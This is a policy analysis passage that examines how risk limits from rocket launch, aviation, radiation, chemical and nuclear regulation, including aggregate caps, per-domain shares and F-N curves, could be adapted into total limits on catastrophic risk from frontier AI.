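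These examples show why a difference between 100 and 149 in a million means little for a single launch, but not why the launch company should get the benefit of the doubt. If estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, launches estimated at 149 will on average be more dangerous than launches estimated at 100. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which after rounding would have stopped launches above 95 in a million. The FAA rejected this as still too precise. But a regulator that cannot measure risk precisely can round up, or set a lower limit to leave a margin, and the FAA's figures on uncertainty are at least as good an argument for doing that as for allowing launches at 149.

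The table applies both rules to the launches described so far. All figures are expected casualties per million launches.

| Launch | Debris | Toxic gas | Blast | Total | Three caps of 30 | Total of 1 in 10,000, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's evenly spread example | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Passes | Passes |
| FAA's debris-only example | 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 | Fails | Passes |
| Falcon 9, 2015, after evacuation | Nearly all | Negligible | Negligible | 86 | Fails | Passes |
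| Falcon 9, 2015, before evacuation | Nearly all | Negligible | Negligible | 118 | Fails | Passes |
| FAA's rounding example | 90 | 9 | 50 | 149 | Fails | Passes |

The fourth row shows a practical effect of the rounding. Under the 2016 rule, the FAA's collective limit would not have required anyone to leave Cape Canaveral before the Falcon 9 launch, although the Air Force's limit of 100 in a million still would have.

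### What the FAA kept apart

A limit on the total risk to the public can still allow a high risk to one person, so the FAA also limits the risk to each individual. It left these individual limits unchanged in 2016. For expendable rockets, which fly only once, the limit was 1 in a million from each hazard, so someone exposed to all three hazards could face a risk of about 3 in a million. For reusable vehicles, the limit was 1 in a million for the whole mission. ACTA pointed out this inconsistency, and the FAA replied that it was outside the scope of the rule.

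The FAA has since removed it. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch licensing now falls under Part 450, a newer set of regulations. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits an individual's risk from the three hazards combined to 1 in a million per launch. Whether replacing separate limits with a total makes a rule stricter depends on the number chosen for the total. Here the rule became stricter because the FAA kept the old number and applied it to the sum. For collective risk it had raised the number, which loosened the limit for most launches.

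The FAA once applied a single debris risk limit of 30 in a million to launch and reentry combined, because two separate limits would have allowed a total of 60 in a million. Since 2016, each has had its own limit of 1 in 10,000, so a mission that reaches orbit and later returns may carry a total risk of 2 in 10,000. This looks like a retreat from the argument for limiting total exposure. The FAA argued in the Federal Register that an operator decides on reentry separately, after checking that the vehicle is healthy, when the launch is over and its risk can no longer be changed. It added that launch and reentry generally endanger different people.

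That defense makes sense for rockets, but it would not justify giving an AI developer a fresh risk allowance for each new model. The danger from a launch ends with the launch, while a released model remains dangerous as its successor is being trained, and both may endanger the same people.

A company can raise the risk it is allowed under a total limit by redefining what the total covers, as SpaceX's Starship shows. Its test flights fell just short of orbit, so the FAA treated each as a single suborbital flight with one limit of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX asked for separate limits for the way up and the way down. The FAA agreed in July 2024, which doubled the permitted total to 2 in 10,000 (Federal Register, 2024). The FAA had a sensible reason to agree, because a Starship that failed after reaching orbit could come down almost anywhere, at a risk 40 to 50 times the limit, whereas the near-orbital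 path kept its debris in the Indian Ocean.

The total in Section 450.101 includes only debris, toxic gas and blast, and the FAA decides about any other hazard case by case. Aircraft have a separate limit on the chance of being hit by dangerous debris. "Critical assets", such as important satellites and launch facilities, also have a separate limit, on the chance that they stop working.

The FAA has also widened what the total covers. The 2014 proposal left out people on ships, while the current rule includes them under the same limit of 1 in 10,000. The FAA's Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an advisory group of industry and government members, objected in its *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026) that some operations the FAA used to approve may no longer be allowed, and that the FAA had never explained why the number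 stayed the same. Launch companies have an obvious interest in a higher limit, but adding sources of risk under an unchanged total does make the rule stricter, as the scope rule predicts.

If an AI regulator with four separate caps added a fifth domain with its own cap, the total permitted risk would rise. Under an aggregate limit, risk from the new domain would count against the existing allowance, so developers would have to reduce risk elsewhere.

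The FAA's total limit applies to each launch separately. Twice as many launches at the limit would mean twice as many expected casualties a year, and the rule doesn't prevent this. The FAA suggested a yearly risk budget for the whole industry to its Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, with limits for each mission based on what the rocket can carry. Some members were intrigued, but the committee could not agree on it.

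### Whether AI meets the same conditions

The FAA could add up launch risks because it had a common unit, a common method and a short list of hazards. Of these three conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the first. The FAA made casualties from debris and gas comparable by counting only injuries above a certain level. An AI regulator could do the same by counting only events above a set severity, such as 1,000 deaths.

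Most current proposals use different units for different kinds of risk. Stelling et al. and Campos et al. would both measure cyber risks in money and biological risks in deaths. Anterola et al. measure harm in a unit specific to each domain, and their cyber estimate starts from about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage. A total counted in deaths would leave out most of that damage. The FAA's treatment of critical assets suggests setting one limit on total deaths and a separate limit on economic losses.

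The lack of a common method is a more serious obstacle. All three rocket hazards usually start with the rocket failing, so they share an estimate of how likely that is. AI domains have no shared starting point. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply one approach to three of them, but the results cannot be added together. For cyberattacks, they produced an illustrative calculation, setting most of the inputs by their own judgment. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. For automated AI research, they based their threshold on the pace of AI progress and did not estimate expected harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how to measure AI risk in a way that allows comparison and also captures how risk builds up across many developers is an open problem.

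Estimates for autonomy hazards could also be much less accurate than those for rocket launches. The FAA was willing to add estimates that might be wrong by a factor of two, and even then it trusted only one significant digit of the sum. Estimates for autonomy hazards could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If one domain dominated the total, as debris often does in rocket launches, mistakes about the others would hardly matter. But this helps only if analysts can estimate the dominant domain well, and nobody knows yet which AI domain dominates.

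Engineers know from physics and long experience how a failing rocket can harm people on the ground, but AI developers disagree about whether to include cyberattacks in their lists of hazards.

AI regulators are therefore in roughly the same position as the FAA in the early 2000s, when it considered one limit on total risk ideal but could not justify a number or add up the hazards. The FAA set separate caps instead and ended up allowing three times the total it had first proposed. AI regulators could avoid that mistake by first writing down a provisional total and then setting each cap well below it.

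## The case for a total divided among domains

After setting a total, a regulator has to turn it into something that a virologist or a network engineer can check. A two-level limit does this either by giving each domain a share of the total or by testing each domain separately and then judging whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, across all domains, on the chance that a developer's models cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An even split gives each of the four domains a cap of 1 in 40,000. The specialists work much as they would under separate caps, but the caps now add up to a total that the regulator chose. The regulator might prefer an uneven split, since some risks are cheaper to reduce than others, and it might leave part of the total unassigned for hazards that nobody has listed. The FAA's launch rule doesn't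 divide its total among hazards, so an operator may use its whole allowance on debris.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Regulators derived the US aviation limit for each failure, 1 in a billion per flight hour, from a total limit.

The history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) begins with the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems, such as flight controls and electrics, caused about 10% of them. They therefore decided to allow no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together.

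To get from this total to a limit that an engineer could use, they had to guess how many different ways an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. Aviation regulators call each of these a *catastrophic failure condition*. An example might be the loss of all control over the tail, whatever combination of broken parts brings it about. The British assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

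limit for each condition = (1 in 1 million × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour.

The Concorde standard at first set a numerical limit only on the sum of all catastrophic failure conditions. The idea of dividing that total came later, when regulators found during certification that it was "onerous and somewhat impractical" to analyze every hazard in order to prove the sum. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of its rules and guidance for large aircraft. It explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until engineers have analyzed all of its systems together. With fixed shares, the team that designs the fuel system can show that its system complies while another team is still working on the landing gear.

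A share can look negligible to the person who checks it. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours over their lifetimes, a failure condition exactly at the limit has roughly a 10% chance of occurring. But with 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures.

### When the assumed number is wrong

The FAA assumes "no more than one hundred" conditions, while EASA assumes "about one hundred" and concedes that the choice was arbitrary. The difference matters because the limit for each condition stays the same however many conditions an aircraft actually has. If it has more than 100, the permitted total rises above the target, and nobody has to approve the increase.

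The table shows how far the total can drift from the target of 100 catastrophic failures per billion flight hours. The last column allows for a tolerance in the FAA guidance, which lets a manufacturer treat a calculated figure of up to 3 in a billion as "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

| Conditions on the aircraft | Permitted failures per billion hours, each condition at the limit | The same, with the tolerance |
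|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 300 | 300 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

With 1,000 conditions, the systems alone could cause one accident every million hours, which is the rate the British started with for accidents from all causes.

These figures are the maximum the rule permits. Real aircraft probably do much better, because many conditions will be well below their limits. The FAA warns that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and it does not rely on them alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable. Manufacturers also cannot use a calculation to dismiss a failure that experience shows can happen. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft that meet all the requirements have had an acceptable safety record, but it is hard to tell how much the division by 100 contributed to that record.

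Regulators can also apply a share to a type of machine that the original count did not cover. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the limit of 1 in a billion to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. If such an aircraft had only 30 catastrophic failure conditions, that limit would give it a total 70% lower than the one the British chose.

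An AI regulator who copied this method would have no accident record to base the total on, and would have to decide directly how much risk is tolerable. There would be only four domains to count, but each contains many pathways, and their number is as uncertain as the number of failure conditions on an aircraft. If the biology specialists identified five separate routes to a pandemic and allowed each one the domain's full share of 1 in 40,000, the limits would then allow biology alone a risk of 1 in 8,000, more than the regulator meant to allow from all four domains. The regulator therefore has to specify that a share covers the whole domain, and somebody has to repeat the count whenever specialists add a pathway or split one in two.

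### A limit for the person and a constraint for the source

In radiation protection, the binding limit applies to a person's total dose, and the limits on individual sources are planning tools. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose recommendations form the basis of nearly all national rules on radiation. It measures dose in millisieverts, a unit that accounts for the harm different kinds of radiation do to different organs. Under its 2007 recommendations, a member of the public should receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. Workers may receive an average of 20 a year over five years, and no more than 50 in any single year. These limits do not apply to emergencies or to the doses patients receive during treatment.

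Each source, such as a power station, also has a *dose constraint*, which is always lower than the limit. At the planning stage, the operator rules out any design that would give somebody a dose above the constraint, then looks among the rest for one that keeps doses as low as reasonably achievable. If a dose exceeds the constraint, the operator has to check whether it could have protected people better and whether the constraint was the right one. The ICRP stresses that constraints are not regulatory limits, so exceeding one is not automatically a violation.

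A person's total exposure matters most for their health, but the ICRP acknowledges that it is rarely possible to assess exposure from every source. Estimates are better for workers than for the public, because an employer usually has the necessary information about the sources at work. But contractors who do maintenance at one nuclear plant after another can build up a dose that no single employer sees. The ICRP therefore wants their employers and the plant operators to cooperate and to take earlier doses into account. Constraints on individual sources are useful because an operator can check its own source without knowing about the others.

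Constraints on radiation sources do not have to add up to the limit. If each source had a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts, a person who received the maximum from three sources would get 0.9 and stay within the limit, but a person who received it from four would get 1.2 and exceed it. A regulator can accept this because few people live near four such sources, and the ICRP presumes that one source will generally dominate. That presumption would be unsafe for AI, because a pandemic or a power grid failure could reach people far from any AI company, and the same person is at risk from every developer at once. Shares for AI would therefore have to add up to the total, across developers as well as domains.

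Radiation doses are also unusually easy to add. According to ICRP guidance, the common unit depends on several assumptions, including that harm rises in proportion to dose with no safe level, and that a dose from inside the body is equivalent to the same dose from outside. Even with a common unit, a limit on the total does not protect everything, because radiation concentrated on the eye can damage it while adding little to the whole-body dose. The ICRP therefore sets separate limits for the eye and the skin. In 2007 its limit for a worker's eyes was 150 millisieverts a year and under review. The ICRP's *Dose limits* now gives 20, averaged over five years, while the limit for the public's total dose is still 1. An AI regulator would also want to be able to tighten the limit for one domain when the evidence changes, without reconsidering the total limit.

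### Testing each hazard and then the whole

Makers of medical devices use a two-level test that doesn't require numbers. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for these devices, a manufacturer lists a device's hazards, estimates the risk from each, and reduces each risk to an acceptable level. It then evaluates the device's overall residual risk and weighs this against the medical benefit.

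The overall evaluation can catch problems that the separate ones miss. Suppose an infusion pump has a dozen minor hazards and an alarm for each. Every alarm makes sense on its own, but a nurse who hears them all day may start to ignore them.

Since its 2019 edition, ISO 14971 has required manufacturers to include a method and criteria for evaluating overall risk in their risk management plans. The standard does not provide a formula or set an acceptable level of risk, but an auditor can check whether a manufacturer followed its own method.

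The two-level rule for high-risk AI systems in Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act has a similar structure but gives no method for reaching the overall judgment. These systems include software that screens job applicants, but a general-purpose model does not fall under Article 9 merely because it could help someone make a pathogen.

### Measure 4.1 of the EU code

For frontier models, the closest equivalent is in a voluntary code, the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

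Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the code defines *tiers* for each systemic risk it identifies. A tier is a measurable level based on what a model can do, and may also account for how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For some less central risks, the developer may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

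The developer must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify why this procedure ensures that they are. It must also include a safety margin, because tests may understate a model's abilities and users may find ways around safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the assessment.

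This is a two-level test, but a developer could satisfy it without considering the total. Each tier applies to a single risk, and the developer justifies its overall judgment by explaining how it uses the tiers. It might argue that each risk is acceptable, so the total must be too. That does not follow if several risks are close to the most that anyone would accept. The argument works only if the developer has set its tiers low enough to keep the combined risk acceptable, as the British regulators tried to do when they divided by 100.

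Measure 3.4 of the code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros. It does not require the same format for every risk. A developer could rate its biological risk "moderate" and put its cyber risk at a 1–2% chance of a billion euros in damage, and nobody could add the two estimates.

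The overall risk in the code also covers only one model, so the developer's other models and those of its competitors do not count toward it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the code, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. Even that few companies could together expose the public to several times the risk acceptable for one model.

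Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Developers publish summaries of these reports only "as necessary", according to the EU AI Office, so outsiders may not learn how a company reached its overall judgment. Anthropic does publish an overall assessment in its Risk Reports, but it has no set method for combining its assessments of individual risks, so readers cannot check how it reached the overall one.

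### What experts think of several limits

Experts appear to prefer several limits to one, although the evidence is indirect. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

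| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risks are unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| There should be several types of threshold with different roles | 1.13 |
| Developers should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
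| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

The low rating for a single threshold does not show that experts reject a limit on the total, because none of the survey's statements about the number of thresholds concerned a total across domains. Other statements in the same group proposed two or more tiers of risk thresholds, so some respondents may have disagreed because they also wanted a lower tier, below which developers need do nothing more. The survey's examples of different types of harm were deaths and economic damage, which can both occur in the same domain. The answers are equally compatible with a two-level limit and with separate caps.

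If a total were divided among domains, developers would usually have to translate their shares into capability thresholds. Schuett and colleagues asked whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Respondents from outside the private sector agreed on average, with a rating of 0.70, while those from the private sector were neutral, at −0.08. This is a sign that companies may resist the translation, although the groups were small and Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive.

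### Whether an overall test is only a signature

Critics of two-level limits can argue that an overall test is a formality if it has no method. After a developer passes its test in each domain, an executive signs a statement that the combined risk is acceptable, and no result could have led the executive to refuse. The experts in the survey agreed with two related concerns, that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23).

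The objection is justified for Article 9(5) and Measure 4.1 as written, because a developer can comply with either without stating what result would make the overall risk unacceptable. A signature identifies someone who is responsible if things go wrong. But that helps little after a catastrophe, and it changes the decision beforehand only if the signer fears the consequences.

ISO 14971 offers a partial answer, which is to make the developer commit to a method before seeing the results. The method can be crude. A total cannot be smaller than its largest part, so if the plausible estimate for one domain exceeds the total limit, the developer fails the overall test without anyone having to add up the estimates. A developer could also promise not to release a model with only a thin safety margin in two or more domains. Either rule can block a release, and an outsider who has the estimates or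 margins can check whether the developer followed it.

An overall judgment also requires a reviewer who has seen the evidence on every hazard. An external reviewer who has read only the misalignment section of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports cannot say whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Aviation suggests a better answer, using the total at the start. The British regulators gave up on proving that Concorde's combined risk met the total, but the total still affected every design because it determined the number each team of engineers had to meet. A regulator who divides the total beforehand has no finished product or launch date to consider, unlike an executive who is asked at the end whether the combined risk is acceptable.

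However, dividing the total requires a risk estimate in every domain, and the estimates for autonomy hazards may be too poor to show whether a developer is within its share. The regulator could still reserve a share for autonomy and subtract it before setting the limits for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, which would then be lower than if autonomy hazards did not exist. For autonomy, the regulator would have to rely on capability thresholds and on somebody's judgment that they keep the risk within the share, because no better method is available. The other three domains would still have numerical limits that a developer could fail to meet.

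## Individual and societal risk limits from industry, applied to AI

An aggregate limit needs a number, and AI has no accident record from which a regulator could calculate one. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors had a similar problem with disasters that had rarely or never happened, and many settled on two kinds of limit. A limit on *individual risk* caps the yearly chance that an activity kills a given person, usually someone who lives or works nearby. A limit on *societal risk* caps the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

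### Why regulators keep both limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, published its figures in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. HSE still relies on the framework behind them.

| What HSE limits | Yearly chance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this, except for unusual groups |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
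| Death of anyone | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| Accident at one site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

HSE calls the zone between the upper and lower figures "tolerable". An operator in that zone must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

These risks are modest for the person who bears them. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in a million shortens an average life by one day. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 shortens it by about four months.

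Neither kind of limit can replace the other. Suppose a factory exposes one neighbor to a 1 in 500 yearly chance of death and endangers nobody else. The societal limit would not rule this out, because the factory cannot cause a disaster, but the neighbor's risk is 20 times HSE's individual limit for the public. Now suppose a chemical store in a town of 100,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 of them. An average resident's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, well within the individual limit, but the chance of the explosion is five times the societal limit.

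HSE admits that its individual limits rarely decide a case, because a hazard that reaches them has usually already alarmed the public. Public concern can also lead to regulation when individual risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities, although such activities had caused few deaths before.

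The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered both kinds of limit. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes a 1980 proposal by the agency's advisory committee, with one set of limits for the people most exposed to a reactor and another for deaths across society. For comparison, the committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours, which is a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of nuclear power, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

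The committee's limits for early deaths were five times stricter. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as about 4,000 deaths.

The NRC's 1986 safety goals do not include this weighting. For an average person within a mile of a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 a year.

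The second goal is meant to protect society, but it limits the average risk per person, so a reactor near a city could kill ten times as many people as one in the countryside and still meet it. The NRC came closer to a societal limit with a guideline it proposed alongside the two goals, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

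### How to read an F-N curve

A societal limit often covers accidents of many sizes, and regulators show it on a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer suggested a similar criterion for reactors in 1967, with severity measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released.

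A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents. The first would kill 5 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The second would kill 50, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and the third would kill 500, with a yearly chance of 1 in a million. To find the height of the curve at 50 deaths, an analyst adds the chances of the second and third accidents and gets 1.01 in 10,000.

The regulator draws a *criterion line* on the same graph, and the works passes if no part of its curve is above the line. TU Delft describes such a line by its height at one death and its slope. HSE gives only the point at 50 deaths and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it. The simplest extension has a slope of −1, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare:

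F = 0.01 ÷ N.

Dutch regulators use a steeper line. They developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, and later applied it to other sites with major hazards:

F = 0.001 ÷ N².

A slope of −2 means that an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. The table compares the invented works with both lines.

| Deaths (N) | Yearly chance of N or more deaths at the works | British line, extended | Dutch line |
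|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 50 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |

The works comfortably passes the British test but fails the Dutch test at all three points, exceeding the limit by a factor of about 28 at 5 deaths and about 250 at the other two.

A steep line expresses the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Dutch policy does not apply this view consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, points out that the cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defenses give every death the same weight, however many people die together.

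### Where AI would fall on the graph

The illustrative cap, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, allows an expected 0.1 deaths a year. Spread over eight billion people, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 80 billion per person, 80,000 times lower than the 1 in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The average person's risk would reach HSE's level if AI caused eight such disasters every year.

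The deaths would not be spread evenly, but this makes little difference. Even if every one of these events struck the same city of a million people, each resident's yearly risk would be only 1 in 10 million. An individual limit therefore gives no protection against disasters of this size, so the public depends entirely on the societal limit. The NRC's two goals would not help either, because both are averages per person.

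Individual risk starts to matter only when an event kills a noticeable fraction of humanity. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, an event would have to kill 80 million people to raise the average person's risk to 1 in a million. If it killed everyone, each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. On its own, that limit would allow a developer to impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction every year, or about 1% over a century. HSE never meant the limit to be used this way, and it holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely.

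The two societal lines are far more demanding when extended to the sizes of disaster that worry AI researchers.

| Deaths | British line, extended | Dutch line, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) |

The illustrative cap is ten times higher than the British line allows and 100,000 times higher than the Dutch line allows. The two lines differ by a factor of 10 at one death, 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, and 10 million at a million deaths. Because this gap grows with the number of deaths, the slope of the line matters much more for AI than its starting point.

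California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold close to HSE's but no maximum probability, so it gives developers no risk limit that they could exceed. Legislators could add HSE's probability limit and require each developer to keep the yearly chance of more than 50 casualties in a single incident below 1 in 5,000. This would be somewhat stricter than the British rule because SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

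### Figures made for one site in one country

HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 goes back to a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, rather than to a theory of acceptable risk. Parliament discussed the study, and after the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that criteria based on this judgment apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The misuse of an AI model has even less in common with a chemical explosion than those accidents do.

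The limit also applies to each site separately. HSE counts all the chemical plant that a company controls in one location as one activity, and does the same for a single pipeline that crosses the country. Britain had about 1,400 major hazard sites in 2009. If every one of them had been exactly at the limit, the country could have expected an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years. A regulator who wanted to use the figure for AI would have to decide how many sites a developer counts as, which the British criterion does not settle. A developer could get a single allowance because it is one company, or more than one because its models are in use everywhere, like a whole industry.

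HSE also doesn't always force operators to reduce risks it calls "intolerable". Its estimates indicated that about 50 of the 1,400 sites each had a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that would harm 50 or more people. Yet HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers these sites, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk. In the short term, operators are supposed to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. That would be a poor model for AI, where almost all of the risk in question is societal.

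Extending the lines to a million deaths raises a different difficulty, because that is 20,000 times the number in HSE's criterion. Few chemical plants could kill a million people, so it has hardly mattered whether the lines make sense at that scale. It matters for AI, where people argue about risks of that size.

Nobody could show that a developer complies with the lowest of these figures, either. The NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 that a large-scale fuel melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. They thought it would be difficult to show with great confidence that the frequency was much lower, because sabotage, earthquakes and other events might cause several systems to fail together. The Dutch line at 1,000 deaths is 100,000 times lower. An AI developer must routinely expect deliberate attackers, and it has no comparable operating history.

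Regulators in different countries also disagree about what is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. The highest figure comes from the British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, which treat 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The lowest comes from the Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels, which treat 1 in a billion as unacceptable. Differences in what the rules cover may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

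Regulators agree much more about individual risk than about societal risk, and many use the same individual limit of 1 in a million a year. But limits on individual risk do almost nothing to limit catastrophic risk from AI, so this international consensus is little help to AI regulators.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their thresholds from other industries or countries. They suggest that AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis instead, because no other industry may offer comparable benefits. Shipping regulators did something similar when they calculated aviation's benefit per death caused, measured by airline revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a bad measure of AI's benefits, since a fundamental scientific discovery may earn the developer little. Such a ratio would also let a developer justify more deaths by earning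 more money, which the public might not accept.

AI researchers have so far borrowed methods from these industries more readily than numerical limits. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that established risk management methods were still used comparatively little for frontier AI. The exceptions they name include the framework by Campos and colleagues and a 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for identifying and analyzing risks systematically. Other researchers have recommended thresholds for particular risks in eight categories, from chemical and biological weapons to deception and discrimination, and argue that companies should adopt imperfect thresholds now because data will remain scarce. An F-N curve could cover only some of those categories, because some harms, such as discrimination, cannot usually be counted as deaths from a single event.

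### What happens when activities merge or split

F-N lines have a logical flaw even within the industries that use them. Evans and Verlander (1997) objected in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because whether an activity passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. An activity whose curve followed the extended British line exactly, from one death to 1,000, would pass with an expected 0.075 deaths a year. Another activity might have only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 10,000. It would fail because the line at 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000, even though its expected deaths are 0.011 a year, about a seventh as many. The FAA's separate caps for rocket launches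 had a similar fault.

The inconsistency appears when two activities come under one owner. If each is exactly at its limit, the two together should be exactly at the limit for both. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example where this fails. Their criterion line is F = 1 ÷ N. One activity has an accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has one that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 a year, so each activity's curve touches the line at one point.

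For the merged activity, Evans and Høj add the two allowances, which gives a line of 2 ÷ N.

| Deaths (N) | Combined frequency of N or more deaths | Combined allowance | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |

The merged activity uses at most 55% of its allowance, although the accidents and their frequencies have not changed. The owner could raise both frequencies by about 80% and still meet the limit. Two activities that were each 50% over the limit would also meet it once they merged.

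A regulator might respond by giving every owner a single line of 1 ÷ N, whatever the owner runs. The merged activity would then fail, because its frequency at 10 deaths is 0.11 and the limit is 0.1. But the owner could pass again by splitting the business into two companies, without making the public any safer.

AI developers have many opportunities to meet a limit by regrouping their activities, because nobody has settled what counts as one activity in AI. A regulator could draw a separate line for each model, domain or developer. Suppose a developer's cyber risk comes mostly from events that kill thousands of people, and its biological risk mostly from events that kill millions. If each domain is slightly over its own line, the developer could ask the regulator to assess them together against the sum of the two lines, and might pass. Regulators would face the same problem whenever they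 added the curves of several domains.

Evans and Verlander would drop the lines and minimize the average harm from accidents. Averages for separate activities can be added together. In Evans and Høj's example, two activities that each cause an expected one death a year cause an expected two in total, regardless of who owns them. A regulator who thinks large accidents are especially bad can give them extra weight before taking the average, as the NRC's advisers did in 1980.

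When AI risk is measured by average harm, the worst scenario can outweigh everything else. A 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths a year, which is 8,000 times as many as the illustrative cap allows from events that kill 1,000. A regulator who limited average harm would in effect be limiting the probability of extinction, which is the number experts are least able to estimate.

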